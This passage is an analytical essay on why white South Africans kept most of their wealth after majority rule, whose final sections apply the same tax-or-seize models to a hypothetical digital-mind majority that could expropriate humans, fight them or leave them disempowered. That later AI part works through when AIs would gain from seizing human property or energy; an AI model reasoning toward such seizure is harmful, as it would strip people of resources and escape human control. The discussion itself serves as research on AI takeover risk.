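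If that is correct, the way the ANC's leaders settled economic policy in the 1990s contributed to the later collapse through its political effects, which Terreblanche and Bond did not emphasise. But the link is fairly loose, because the unions' wish for a different economic policy did not require Zuma's associates to steal from Eskom.

### Lieberman's favourable verdict

The political scientist Evan Lieberman thinks the argument about growth has drawn attention away from what went well. *Until We Have Won Our Liberty* (2022) focuses on the 2019 election and the municipality of Mogale City, west of Johannesburg. Lieberman asks what anyone could reasonably have expected from a poor majority, a frightened minority and a state designed to serve only the minority. By that standard, and without denying the unemployment or the theft, he rates South Africa's democracy a qualified success. Elections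 have been free, courts have ruled against presidents, and the press has exposed corruption. The government has also built houses for millions of people and brought them water, electricity and medical treatment, which Lieberman treats as a gain in dignity as well as in living standards.

Critics can fairly complain that comparing the present with apartheid, or with the war that did not happen, sets a low bar. A jobless 25-year-old in Mogale City remembers neither apartheid nor the threat of war. Lieberman's evidence also supports the political half of the settlement more than the economic half, since the vote and the courts did not depend on low company taxes or open capital markets. The state, however, paid for the houses and clinics largely by taxing the people whose wealth the settlement had left alone, and it could do so for as long as they stayed and the economy grew.

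## Why majority governments left minority wealth largely in place

In 1994 white South Africans were about 13 per cent of the population and could no longer win a national vote alone. The ANC could have used ordinary legislation to raise income tax, put a levy on large fortunes or buy out the mines. A promise made during the talks would not explain its restraint for long, since a later parliament can usually reverse it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that political institutions settle who will hold power in the future as well as who benefits today, and that democracy gives citizens more power both now and later. A minority that accepts majority rule therefore gives up its main means of enforcing the terms on which it accepted. If it still has most of its wealth thirty years later, either something has stopped the majority's leaders from taking that wealth or they have had continuing reasons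 to leave it alone.

### How an elite can lose the vote and keep its influence

In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) model a society with a small elite and many citizens. They distinguish formal power, which comes from political institutions, from effective power, which comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to act together. In each period the two groups compete, and the winner chooses the economic rules for that period and the political regime for the next.

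The elite's power equals what its members spend on politics, multiplied by how effective the spending is. The spending can go on lobbying, bribes, capturing a party or hiring thugs. The citizens' power is the sum of their own spending, a random amount that depends on how well they organise that year, and a fixed bonus that they receive only in a democracy.

Citizens spend little on political influence because each has little to gain and can leave the effort to others. A policy that moved R1 billion from other South Africans to whites in 1993 would have brought each white person nearly seven times what it cost each of the others. Members of the elite keep spending until another rand would add only a rand to their expected gain. When democracy gives citizens extra political power, the elite's lead shrinks and more spending becomes worthwhile, so its members spend until they have restored the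 lead. If a rand buys as much influence in a democracy as before, the added spending exactly cancels the citizens' extra power. The elite then gets its preferred economic rules as often as under dictatorship, a result Acemoglu and Robinson call invariance.

Their historical example is the American South, where planters lost the Civil War and their slaves but kept a low-wage plantation economy through violence, restrictions on movement and the removal of black voting rights. They also work out a milder case, "captured democracy", in which democracy survives but the elite still gets the economic policy it wants, because the political system is harder to change than economic policy.

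Invariance fails if political spending has less effect in a democracy, or if the citizens' bonus is large enough that the elite gives up. A somewhat smaller bonus can backfire, because it makes future democracy worse for the elite and gives its members more reason to fight now. The elite is also less likely to dominate if it has less to gain from controlling policy, for example because workers can easily move to other employers.

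Captured democracy is the better description of South Africa, where whites made no serious attempt to take the vote back. Econ3x3's *The politics of economic change* (2022) gives examples of what the elite spent on influence. Business supplied technical support and data for scenario-planning exercises during the transition, and the government's draft of the 1998 Competition Act changed significantly before it became law. But policy did not stay the same under democracy. State grants have spread and the racial income gap has narrowed, so the elite's spending offset only part of what the majority had gained.

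The main objection to the theory is that effective power is hard to observe except through its results. If policy favours the rich, one can always say that they must have invested enough in gaining power. A proper test would need a record of the spending, but South African parties did not have to disclose private donations until 2021.

### Why mobile capital makes democracy tolerable

Owners may not have to spend anything on politics if they can credibly threaten to leave. Carles Boix's *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) bases a theory of democratisation on this idea. In his theory, the rich accept democracy if they would lose less to taxes than they would by keeping the poor out of power by force. Taxes are lower where incomes are fairly equal, because voters have less to gain from redistribution, and where capital is mobile, because voters know that high rates would drive it away. Bankers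 can therefore accept democracy more easily than landlords, who cannot move their land.

Elisabeth Wood's *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000), which compares South Africa with El Salvador, argues that strikes, township revolts and the sanctions that followed reduced the return on investing under apartheid until business leaders had more to gain from a settlement than from continued repression. In her account, owners accepted political inclusion in return for protection of their assets, and the openness of the world economy made them more confident that the protection would last.

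Bedasso's *Political transition in a small open economy* (2014) applies similar reasoning to South Africa. A credible threat of capital flight makes democracy more tolerable to the elite because it gives future voters a reason to grant tax concessions. He adds that inequality has to be low enough for the poor to find the concessions worthwhile, since people who receive almost nothing from the existing economy have little reason to protect it.

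South Africa fits Wood's half of the argument fairly well. The long fall in private investment began after 1976, the year of the Soweto uprising, though the gold price also fell sharply in the 1980s, so protest does not explain all of the decline. The country fits Boix's half less well, because it was one of the most unequal in the world and much of its wealth consisted of mines and farms that their owners could not move. Haggard and Kaufman, in *Inequality and Regime Change*, find that more equal countries tend to be more democratic, but that it is much less clear that equality causes transitions to democracy.

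Ansell and Samuels (2015), in *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, object that these theories treat the rich as one group facing the poor. They think the decisive contest is between rival economic elites. White economic elites did fare differently after 1994. Farm deregulation and tariff cuts hurt some farmers and industrialists, while the largest companies, including mining houses and insurers, gained the freedom to invest abroad. The whites who did best were often those who could most easily move their wealth abroad.

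The ANC itself decided how easy it would be to move capital out of the country. Until March 1995, foreigners who sold South African investments had to take their money out through a separate currency, the financial rand, which traded at a discount. This meant finding another foreigner willing to buy in and, although some money got around the system, usually taking a loss. The government abolished the financial rand and then relaxed the controls on residents in stages.

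Hirsch and Levy point to a reason for orthodox policy that had little to do with economics. Policymakers felt they had to calm worries about the ANC's ideology. Investors were readier to believe the worst of a movement with communist allies, so the ANC had to be more orthodox than a conservative party to get the same response.

### An illustration: tax or seize

A simple calculation shows how flight limits taxation and what else must be true for owners to be safe. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from South African data.

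Suppose the minority's income is 100. If the government taxes it at rate *t*, owners move some of it abroad, hide it or stop producing it. The tax base falls to 100(1 − *et*), where *e* measures how strongly owners respond. Revenue is the rate multiplied by the base, 100*t*(1 − *et*). It rises until *t* = 1/(2*e*), then falls as the shrinking base outweighs the higher rate. At the peak, the government collects 25/*e* and half the base has gone.

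The government could also seize everything. If the seized assets go on producing a fraction *k* of their former income, seizure brings in 100*k*. It pays only if 100*k* is greater than 25/*e*, so *k* must be above 1/(4*e*).

| Flight (*e*) | Tax rate that raises most | Revenue | Seizure pays if *k* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5 | 0.125 |

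When *e* rises from 1 to 2, the best tax falls from 50 to 25 per cent and the revenue falls from 25 to 12.5. Boix relies on this effect. If repression costs the owners 20 a year, they would repress to avoid paying 25 but would accept paying 12.5.

The last column shows that the more easily owners can avoid tax, the less revenue a government gives up by seizing their assets instead. With *e* at 2, seizure raises more than taxation if the seized assets still produce more than 12.5 per cent of their old income. Mobility protects wealth from taxes, but it prevents seizure only if it also makes *k* very small.

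With some assets it does. A bank consists largely of deposits, contracts and staff, all of which can go elsewhere, and owners usually have months of warning while parliament debates a seizure. A platinum mine cannot move, but its income still depends on engineers, credit, spare parts and foreign buyers. Several things can reduce *k*:

- managers and technicians leave
- owners move cash and patents abroad, or let equipment wear out, before the seizure
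- foreign courts or governments block sales of the product
- the state gives the jobs to political allies who cannot do them
- the previous owners or their supporters resist by force

Compensation affects the government's choice similarly. If a mine keeps 60 of its 100 in income after nationalisation and *e* is 1, the government gets 35 a year more by taking the mine without compensation than by taxing it. Taxing is better if compensating the owners costs more than 35 a year. The government also has to count the losses from other companies, which may cut their investment because they expect to be nationalised next.

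The calculation leaves out wages. If the majority loses jobs when capital leaves, the best tax rate for the majority is lower than the one that raises the most revenue. White South Africans' net contribution in 2019 was about 30 per cent of their pre-tax income. That would be the revenue-maximising rate if *e* were about 1.7, but the government may have taxed below the revenue-maximising rate.

South Africa's *k* is hard to estimate. Zimbabwe's collapse after its government began seizing white farms suggests a low value, though reckless money-printing and other policies contributed. Eskom's decline under political appointees suggests that by the 2010s *k* would have been low for any complicated company. In 1994 the state had more competent officials, but many of them were the people whose departure the ANC feared.

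### Skills that nobody can confiscate

Government policy had produced the white near-monopoly of professional and managerial skills that helped persuade the ANC to put radical reform aside. Levy and colleagues recount in their 2014 study that apartheid governments had reserved skilled manual jobs for whites, employed unskilled whites in the public sector at relatively high wages, and paid for good white schools and universities. By 1993 well under 10 per cent of economically active whites did blue-collar work. Most whites could earn a good living from their skills, so they no longer needed the racial labour laws, which the government had phased out in the 1980s.

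A government can take over a farm, but it cannot transfer an engineer's skills to someone else. It can only tax the engineer's salary, and the engineer can emigrate. After 1994, faster growth made scarce skills more valuable, and skilled professionals earned an unusually high premium over other workers. This benefited mostly whites and did not depend on any agreement.

Skills protected a much broader group than shareholdings did. Levy and colleagues rank each country's population by spending. In 2000 the 15 per cent of people just below the top 5 per cent accounted for 32.2 per cent of all spending in South Africa, compared with 29.8 per cent in Brazil and 26.5 per cent in Turkey. These were the comfortable professional households that apartheid had set out to create.

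This protection should fade as black South Africans gain qualifications, and to some extent it has, since Africans now make up a large part of the top tenth of earners. It has lasted longer than it had to because most state schools remained poor, a failure the settlement does little to excuse. Scarce skills also explain high white salaries better than large fortunes, because heirs can live on dividends without having those skills themselves.

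### Courts and the hegemonic preservation thesis

The legal scholar Ran Hirschl argues in *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), a study of Canada, New Zealand, Israel and South Africa, that elites often give courts more power when they expect to lose elections. In what he calls the hegemonic preservation thesis, politicians who face defeat act together with business and senior judges. The politicians want to put some policies beyond their successors' reach, business wants limits on government interference, and the judges want more influence. They can present the courts' new powers as a victory for human rights, and many of them may believe it is one.

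The NP's behaviour fits this account closely, since the party came to favour judicial review at about the time it had reason to fear a black majority. It had detained thousands of people without trial, and for decades it had rejected any bill of rights that would let judges overrule parliament. In 1986, with the townships in revolt, its justice minister asked the South African Law Commission to investigate the protection of group and individual rights.

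One objection to Hirschl's argument is that the ANC also wanted a bill of rights. The Harare Declaration, which the ANC wrote and the Organisation of African Unity issued in 1989, called for an entrenched one. People who had spent years in prison without proper trials had their own reasons to distrust unchecked governments. Hirschl can explain why the NP changed its mind, but the ANC did not have to concede much on this issue.

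The new courts did not always side with owners either. A 2002 law ended private ownership of mineral rights and made the state custodian of the country's minerals. Companies could convert rights they were using into state licences, but holders of unused rights could lose them. Agri South Africa, a farmers' organisation, took up the case of a company that had lost its coal rights. In 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled that this was not expropriation, because the state had not itself acquired the rights, and so no compensation was due. The ANC had changed the legal basis of the country's most important industry without paying for it, although working mines stayed in private hands.

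From 2004 to 2009, the ANC could also have rewritten the constitution's property clause without help from any other party, but it did not try. Amending the bill of rights, which contains the clause, requires the support of two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces. The ANC won more than two-thirds of the vote in 2004 and led every provincial government from then until 2009. The courts may have restrained it before 2004, but during those five years the clause survived mainly because the party's leaders did not want to change it.

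### Constitutions written by outgoing elites

In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo test whether inherited constitutions generally protect old elites. They list 122 transitions to democracy since 1800 and find that 80 of the new democracies began under a constitution that a dictatorship had adopted. Twenty-six of those 80 later replaced it.

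Democracies with inherited constitutions spend less and tax less progressively than those that write their own. This finding comes from comparing countries with themselves over time, allowing for income, growth, population, natural resources and worldwide trends.

| Difference from democracies with their own constitutions | Points of GDP | After allowing for the type of dictatorship that came before |
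|---|---|---|
| Total government spending | −1.78 | −1.56 |
| Social spending | −0.51 | −0.80 |
| Taxes on income, profits and capital gains | −0.58 | −0.52 |

The spending data start in 1950 and the other two series in the 1970s. The effects are real but fairly small. South Africa's total tax revenue rose by about 5 percentage points as a share of national income between 2004 and 2007, without any change to the property clause.

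Albertus and Menaldo also explain why such constitutions survive. Opponents of a clause may disagree about what should replace it. This happened in South Africa in 2021, when the ANC and the EFF both wanted to allow expropriation without compensation, but the EFF also wanted the state to hold all land and voted against the ANC's amendment. The constitution also helps former rulers coordinate, because they all know to resist if the government breaks a particular clause.

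It is hard to separate the effect of a constitution from the strength of the people who wrote it. An elite that can dictate a constitution can probably also resist taxes in other ways. The third column is meant to address this by using the type of the old regime, but that is a crude measure of how strong the regime's supporters were. An earlier article, Albertus and Menaldo (2013), found that democracy increases redistribution only if elites are politically weak during the transition, for example because of revolutionary pressure. The elite's strength at the time of the handover may therefore matter more than the constitution.

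South Africa is the book's opening example, but it is missing from the list of 122 transitions, probably because the researchers count a country as a democracy only after control of the executive has passed from one party to another, and the ANC has led every government since 1994. Their rules would apparently have grouped it with Spain and Poland, which began under an old constitution and soon replaced it. South Africa's apartheid parliament enacted the 1993 constitution, and an elected assembly wrote its 1996 replacement. The statistics therefore provide little evidence about South Africa, and the book's remark that the country's democracy was not created by the people does not account for that elected assembly.

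### Provinces that deliver services

*Federal Institutions and the Democratic Transition* (2012), by the economist Robert Inman and the legal scholar Daniel Rubinfeld, offers an unusual explanation for the whites' confidence. The constitution left most taxes to the national government but had the nine provinces run schools and hospitals. Inman and Rubinfeld assume that the new majority controls national taxation and that the old elite controls at least one important province. Each side then decides something that matters to the other, and they face the same choices every year.

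If the majority taxes the elite too heavily, the elite's province can provide worse services to the poor people who live there. The majority therefore weighs more money now against worse schools and clinics later, and holds back if it is patient enough and cares enough about those services. The elite also has a reason to provide good services, since bad ones would invite higher taxes. Inman and Rubinfeld modelled this as a game and showed that it can settle into a stable pattern that the elite prefers to continued white rule. They then fitted the model to the South African economy at the time of the transition, and found stable outcomes for plausible estimates of how much the majority wanted redistribution and how impatient it was. They were less confident about the future under Jacob Zuma, whom they regarded as a populist.

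The NP won the Western Cape in 1994, but only with substantial support from coloured voters, as Levy and colleagues note. No province had a white majority. The Western Cape held only about a tenth of the country's people, and most of them had not voted for the ANC, so threatening their clinics would have put little pressure on the party. The provinces depend on the national government for almost all their money, and it can step in if a province fails to do its job. In 2006 the national government also moved the payment of social grants to a national agency.

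The years 2004–2009 are a rough test of the theory. The ANC led all nine provinces, so the old elite had no services to withhold and, under the theory, tax rates should have risen. Total tax revenue rose, but much of the increase came from booming company profits. The government cut the main company tax rate from 30 to 28 per cent and left the top rate of income tax at 40 per cent. Elite control of the Western Cape therefore cannot explain the ANC's restraint in those years.

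### New leaders with old assets

The governments' restraint is easier to explain if their leaders had come to share the owners' interests. Robinson (2010), in *Elites and Institutional Persistence*, argues that South Africa's transition destroyed the white political elite but left much of the white economic elite in place. The institutions that had earned large profits for the old elite could do the same for a new one. He connects this to sociologist Robert Michels's iron law of oligarchy, which holds that organised minorities always rule and that those who overthrow a ruling minority soon become one themselves.

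Robinson's evidence starts with a 1993 deal in which Sanlam sold 10 per cent of the insurer Metropolitan Life to a group led by Nthato Motlana, Mandela's former doctor and a former secretary of the ANC Youth League. Robinson then identified the company boards on which ANC legislators and national executive members had sat since 1994. Cyril Ramaphosa and Tokyo Sexwale were the most prominent, and Max Sisulu, Walter Sisulu's son, held an unusually large number of directorships.

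Co-optation changes the calculation in the illustration. A minister with no shares compares what the treasury would get from taxing the company with what it would get from seizing it. A minister whose family owns part of the company would also lose money personally either way, while the revenue would go to the whole country. That loss can easily exceed the minister's share of the public gain, even if seizure would benefit the country as a whole.

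However, a map of directorships does not show whether the connections changed anyone's views. Companies also appoint politicians to win contracts, and several of the best-known directors had left office before they grew rich. Robinson himself calls the iron law only a plausible interpretation. It fits some policies better than others. For example, new shareholders in a dominant company gain from weak competition law but do not obviously gain from high interest rates, which ruined many of the early empowerment deals.

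The growth of the black middle class had a similar effect without any deals. In 1994 a higher tax on the top tenth of earners would have fallen almost entirely on people who had never voted for the ANC, but by 2019 it would also have fallen on teachers, officials and managers who voted for the party.

### Lenders

ANC leaders had good reason to take lenders seriously, since their own sanctions campaign had depended on them. In August 1985 American banks stopped renewing South Africa's short-term loans. The rand collapsed, and the government suspended repayments. The loan cutoff did more immediate damage than the armed struggle had, and the same banks would decide whether to lend to the next government.

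Lenders can influence policy without demanding anything, by charging more when they are nervous. Government debt was about 49 per cent of GDP in 1995, so a one-percentage-point rise in the average interest rate would eventually have cost about half a per cent of GDP a year, roughly what Terreblanche's wealth tax might have raised. If the tax had worried lenders that much, higher interest payments would have used up all the revenue. Such a small tax seems unlikely to have had that effect, but a finance minister could not have been sure beforehand.

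The government owed most of its debt in rand, to South African pension funds, insurers and banks. Lenders and owners were therefore partly the same institutions, and Old Mutual or Sanlam could respond to a policy they disliked by selling government bonds as well as by cancelling an investment. Foreigners mattered mainly because the country needed dollars for imports and the Reserve Bank had so few.

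Pressure from lenders was strongest in the mid-1990s and much weaker by 2007, when government debt was low. If lenders had been the main restraint, the ANC should have become noticeably bolder as the debt fell. It spent more on grants and public works but left ownership alone.

### Which mechanisms needed a pact

Even if the ANC had won power by force and promised nothing, capital flight, scarce skills and nervous lenders would have constrained its government. Companies can delay investment without coordinating with one another. Econ3x3 describes an implicit threat not to invest when parliament was considering the Competition Act, and calls the resulting influence the "holding power" of big business. The threat worked because ministers could infer it without being told.

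The courts and the provinces did require an agreement, because each side had to accept the amendment rules, the property clause and the division of powers. But the negotiators wrote these terms into public documents. Co-optation depended on private deals between particular companies and people. It did not need a general bargain between business and the ANC, and most of the deals came after the main policy decisions.

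A pact could still have mattered by changing how strong the other mechanisms were. In the illustration, a government that lifts exchange controls and lets *e* rise from 1 to 2 gives up half the revenue it could have raised. For critics who want to show that a promise to business shaped later policy, the relaxation of these controls is a better place to look than the absence of nationalisation, which can be explained without such a promise.

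Zimbabwe is a useful comparison because its pact had an end date. Under the 1979 Lancaster House agreement, its first majority government had to follow strict protections for owners when acquiring farmland, and it could not amend those protections for ten years without unanimous support in the lower house. The protections lapsed in 1990, but white farmers kept most of their land for another decade. Since the pact no longer protected them, their exports and expertise are the most likely explanation.

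The seizures began in earnest in 2000, just after Robert Mugabe had lost a referendum and begun to fear losing an election. The farms were no easier to run without their owners than they had been in 1990, so *k* had not risen. Mugabe needed land to reward his supporters and was prepared to accept the economic damage. Robinson argues that rulers who want to stay in office may prefer benefits they can direct to their followers, even if total income falls. The risk of flight, the need for a minority's skills and dependence on lenders protect that minority's wealth only when leaders care about later economic output.

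## Could a human minority keep its resources after losing political control?

White South Africans kept most of their wealth after 1994 partly because it would have produced much less without them. Humans might one day need similar protection if digital minds (AI systems or other computer-based minds that might have interests and rights of their own) came to outnumber them and hold political power. Humans would then be in roughly the position of white South Africans in 1994, with most of the property and too few votes to defend it.

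The population balance between humans and digital minds could shift much faster than the balance between groups did in South Africa. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that anyone who can pay for the hardware can copy software exactly, so population growth that takes humans centuries might take digital minds a fraction of a human lifetime. Ordinary democratic principles would then give the digital majority control over welfare payments and property law.

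Humans have not lost political control to AI systems, which today own nothing, cannot vote and cannot make enforceable contracts. Nobody who writes about digital minds seems to have compared humans with white South Africans, so the comparison is this report's own inference and is fairly speculative.

Most of the protections that white South Africans had would be weaker for a human minority. If digital minds did all the skilled work, they would not need human engineers. Owners who wanted to move capital abroad would have to find a country that digital minds did not also control, and the lenders would probably be digital minds too. A constitution protects a minority when opponents struggle to win the two-thirds majority needed to amend it, but digital minds could reach that majority very quickly by copying themselves unless the rules limited votes for copies. Co-optation might still protect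 humans if members of the new majority acquired assets of their own.

### Why AIs might leave human property alone

The most optimistic argument is a version of co-optation. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property, so that they would lose something if the legal order broke down. Assadi compares this to Alaska, where property outside federal hands is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could seize it by amending the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, or by fighting a war they would easily win. Assadi thinks they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because every other owner would wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. By the same reasoning, AIs with property would worry about seizing human property, even if the humans were idle and lived entirely on rents and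 dividends.

The proposal resembles black economic empowerment, in which black partners held shares in the same companies as white investors, so a botched nationalisation would have ruined both. But a digital majority could cancel the humans' shares and keep its own. The company would carry on as before, and the remaining shareholders would own more of it.

Assadi accepts that the argument fails if AIs have something better to coordinate on than existing property law. A single AI might become so capable so quickly that it needed no partners. Assadi puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent. AIs might also cooperate so well that they no longer needed property rules. Assadi doubts this, because even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree when they cannot check each other's strength or bind their future selves. Finally, AIs might respect property among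 themselves but exclude humans. This possibility matters most for the comparison with South Africa, whose white governments did something very similar.

### Trade between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, base their argument on trade more than on precedent. In their model, humans and AIs get payoffs of 1,000 each if both attack and 3,000 each if neither does. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and end up with 1,000. Promising not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce the promise.

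However, courts can enforce small contracts, such as an AI's agreement to design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more than a successful attack, so both sides prefer to keep trading. This is why Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages.

They leave impatience out of the calculation and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges, which is too optimistic. If a side values each exchange at even 0.06 per cent less than the one before, the total never exceeds 5,000, however long the trade lasts. An AI would have reason to discount this way if it expected humans to run out of things to sell. With one exchange a day, it would prefer to attack if it expected the trade to last less than about four and a half years. The payoffs are invented, so the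 exact figure means little, but the expected length of the trade clearly matters a great deal.

How long humans will have something to sell is uncertain. Salib and Goldstein wrote that people were still far better than machines at handling physical objects, as in folding laundry, but they did not expect this to last very long. In January 2026, Assadi noted that the best AIs still struggled to shop online and book flights, but was sure they would eventually manage.

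Salib and Goldstein argue that even if AIs became better at everything, comparative advantage could allow trade with humans to continue. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. An AI that was short of computer chips might likewise hire humans to maintain its servers and save the chips for more valuable tasks. This works only if humans do not consume whatever the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would do better to take over the power supply and let humans starve. Shulman and Bostrom add that competition among AI copies could push wages down to the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a human needs to live.

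South Africa's mines and farms needed African workers for a century, but this did not protect African property. By Terreblanche's account, white politicians and businessmen pushed Africans off the land to get their labour cheaply. A group whose work is useful has some assurance that it will survive, but owning property may make it less willing to work for low pay, which would give the people in power a reason to take that property. Salib and Goldstein answer that workers with enforceable rights are more productive partners. That may well be true, but black South Africans could not enforce such rights against a state they did not control, and humans under a hostile digital majority would be in the same position.

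### The tax-or-seize example with idle owners

In the earlier illustration, *k* is the fraction of the minority's old income that its assets go on producing after a government seizes them. South Africa's *k* was probably low because the owners, managers and engineers might have left. If AIs already ran the mines, banks and laboratories, removing the human shareholders would disrupt very little, so *k* would be high.

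With *k* at 0.9 and *e* at 1, the best tax brings in 25 and seizure brings in 90. The digital majority therefore gains more from seizure unless seizure makes it lose more than 65 a year in some other way.

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* makes a similar point about states run by humans with obedient AI. Such a state could expropriate the owners and the AIs would go straight back to work, so it would have no economic reason to keep the owners happy. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all valuable human work) agrees that institutions would lose their incentive to care about people, but expects money to become more important as a result. Both can be right, but money is only useful to people if someone will enforce their claim to it.

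The value of *e* may also be too favourable to humans. Idle owners who could not hide their assets or move them abroad could hardly respond to taxes. If *e* were 0.1, a tax of 100 per cent would raise 90, the same as seizure. The majority could then take everything through taxes without formally abolishing anyone's property. For instance, it could tax land based on its value as a site for computers, and few human households could afford that tax.

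### Could fear of precedent cost more than 65?

Assadi's main evidence that seizing property causes economic losses is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918–1921, under which the state nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. Assadi says industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. A loss on that scale could easily exceed the gain from taking human property. But the Bolsheviks took property from almost everyone during a civil war, while a digital majority could take it only from humans.

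South Africa under white rule is a better test of selective seizure, and it counts against Assadi. In 1913 the state barred Africans from buying most of the country's land, and it removed many of them from land they already occupied. White owners did not conclude that they would be next, because the law discriminated by race and they were white. Private investment was still high in the mid-1970s, after decades of removals. It fell later, but much more because of strikes, uprisings and sanctions than because whites feared losing their own land.

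Assadi discusses a similar American case, in which President Andrew Jackson broke treaties with the Cherokees and expelled them from their land. Tribes further west had good reason not to trust American offers after that, which made later wars costlier, and Assadi concludes that the policy was irrational even from a selfish point of view. But the people who lost trust were other Native Americans, because white landowners had no reason to expect the same treatment.

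In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, AXRP host Daniel Filan asked why AIs would not take property only from those who do no useful work. Assadi, chief of staff at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, answered that no AI could be sure of remaining useful. An AI that is useful today will probably be obsolete when better ones arrive, and it would then lose its savings if AIs had established that the strong may take from the useless. White South Africans had no comparable worry about rules based on race, because they did not expect their own race to change.

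This is the best reason to think that AIs would behave differently from apartheid's beneficiaries, but it depends on which rule they choose. A ban on owning property without working would threaten every ageing AI, while a ban on human ownership would threaten none of them. The reason therefore applies to the second ban only if AIs believe that a majority willing to adopt it would later adopt the first.

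Filan also imagined a group of superior AIs that made up 60 per cent of the workforce and would never become obsolete. Assadi replied that the other 40 per cent might strike, or demand higher pay, if they saw humans lose everything. Filan pointed out that the superior AIs could then destroy the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the same computers, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi thought that the weaker AIs might wreck their computers first, and that an economy would always need some small, cheap AIs for repetitive jobs. Neither could say how well the superior AIs could protect the computers.

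How much of the economy humans own also affects whether the fear is worth 65. The table holds human income at 100 and varies its share of the total.

| Human share of all income | AI income | Loss of AI income that would deter seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | above 65% |
| 10% | 900 | above 7.2% |
| 1% | 9,900 | above 0.66% |
| 0.01% | 999,900 | above 0.0065% |

If humans owned half of everything, seizing their property would be a mistake only if it caused a collapse like that of War Communism. If they owned 1 per cent, a small loss of confidence would be enough to make it a mistake. In that case, an AI could expect its share of the proceeds to raise its income by about 0.66 per cent, so it should refuse to take part if it thinks the precedent adds more than about a 1-in-150 chance each year of losing its own income. A cautious AI might put the risk that high even if it mostly trusted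 its allies.

The table understates the risk to the smallest shares. A tiny and unusual minority is easier to treat as an exception, so taking its property would frighten other owners less. Still, humans who let their share of the economy shrink would be a much less tempting target than humans who insisted on keeping most of it.

Filan also warned that a single seizure could start a chain reaction. If each of 100 AIs independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of attempting one, the chance that at least one will try is about 39 per cent. With 500 AIs, it is about 92 per cent. Assadi replied that AIs might police each other, as the American government could have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land, though it did not.

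### What idle owners could withhold

People who live on dividends can't strike as workers can, because they have no labour to withdraw. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, consider giving every citizen a "kill switch" that could shut down or destroy a piece of valuable equipment. They admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous, and they offer it mainly to illustrate what direct control over capital would mean.

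In the tax-or-seize example, kill switches would protect owners by lowering *k*. To make seizure less profitable than the tax of 25, owners would have to reduce *k* from 0.9 to below 0.25, so the switches would have to disable more than 72 per cent of what the assets could otherwise produce. The owners would also have to convince the majority that they would use the switches, even though doing so would destroy their own livelihood. A majority that wrote the laws could ban the switches, or build replacement equipment before seizing the assets.

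Humans could also fight. Assadi notes that insurgents often inflict heavy damage on a much stronger opponent, and Salib and Goldstein use a standard theory of war to show why the prospect of such damage might keep the peace. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect, on average, 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that.

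The same theory is much less comforting when the sides are unequal. If AIs had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, humans could expect to end up with about 1 per cent by fighting, and AIs would concede at most about 2 per cent to avoid it. Both sides would still prefer peace, but its terms could leave humans with almost nothing. Assadi comes close to accepting this. Assadi considers President Thomas Jefferson's plan for the Cherokees economically rational, though not just. Jefferson planned to teach them modern farming and then pressure them into selling the land they no longer needed, perhaps nine-tenths of it.

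Trammell and Ho also mention a more hopeful precedent. Almost every rich country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, and such an arrangement could in principle last. But most of these people can vote, nearly all have relatives who work, and most of the elderly used to work themselves. Humans under a digital majority would have fewer such ties, although the early generations of AIs might have been trained to care about humans.

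The strongest protection may therefore be the ability to shape what the majority wants, which white South Africans never had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans could create a supermajority of digital minds with good lives who wanted to keep the arrangement and would design their successors to want it too. If that worked, the values of *k* and *e* would hardly matter, because the majority would not be looking for a profitable moment to seize humans' resources.

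### Staying rich while losing ground

Humans could keep their property and still lose their economic position. Europe's landowning aristocracies entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system. Over the next century or two they became a minor force, in many countries without any expropriation. The fastest growth was in factories and railways, which other people often founded, and rents from farmland did not keep up. Human investors might have the same trouble, because they could not buy shares in companies that did not exist yet, and AIs that founded new companies would keep part of what they built.

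Suppose humans start with all the wealth, and their wealth grows by 10 per cent a year while total wealth grows by 30 per cent. After 20 years, humans are 6.7 times as rich as before but own only 3.5 per cent of the total. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the term "peaceful human disempowerment" for outcomes like this, in which humans lose most of their relative wealth and influence but suffer no violence and keep at least some of their rights. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property whatever humans do, simply because they will earn more and invest it.

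White South Africans have had a mild version of this experience. Their average income has risen since 1993, while their share of the country's wealth has fallen substantially. The change has been tolerable partly because they are still far richer than most other South Africans.

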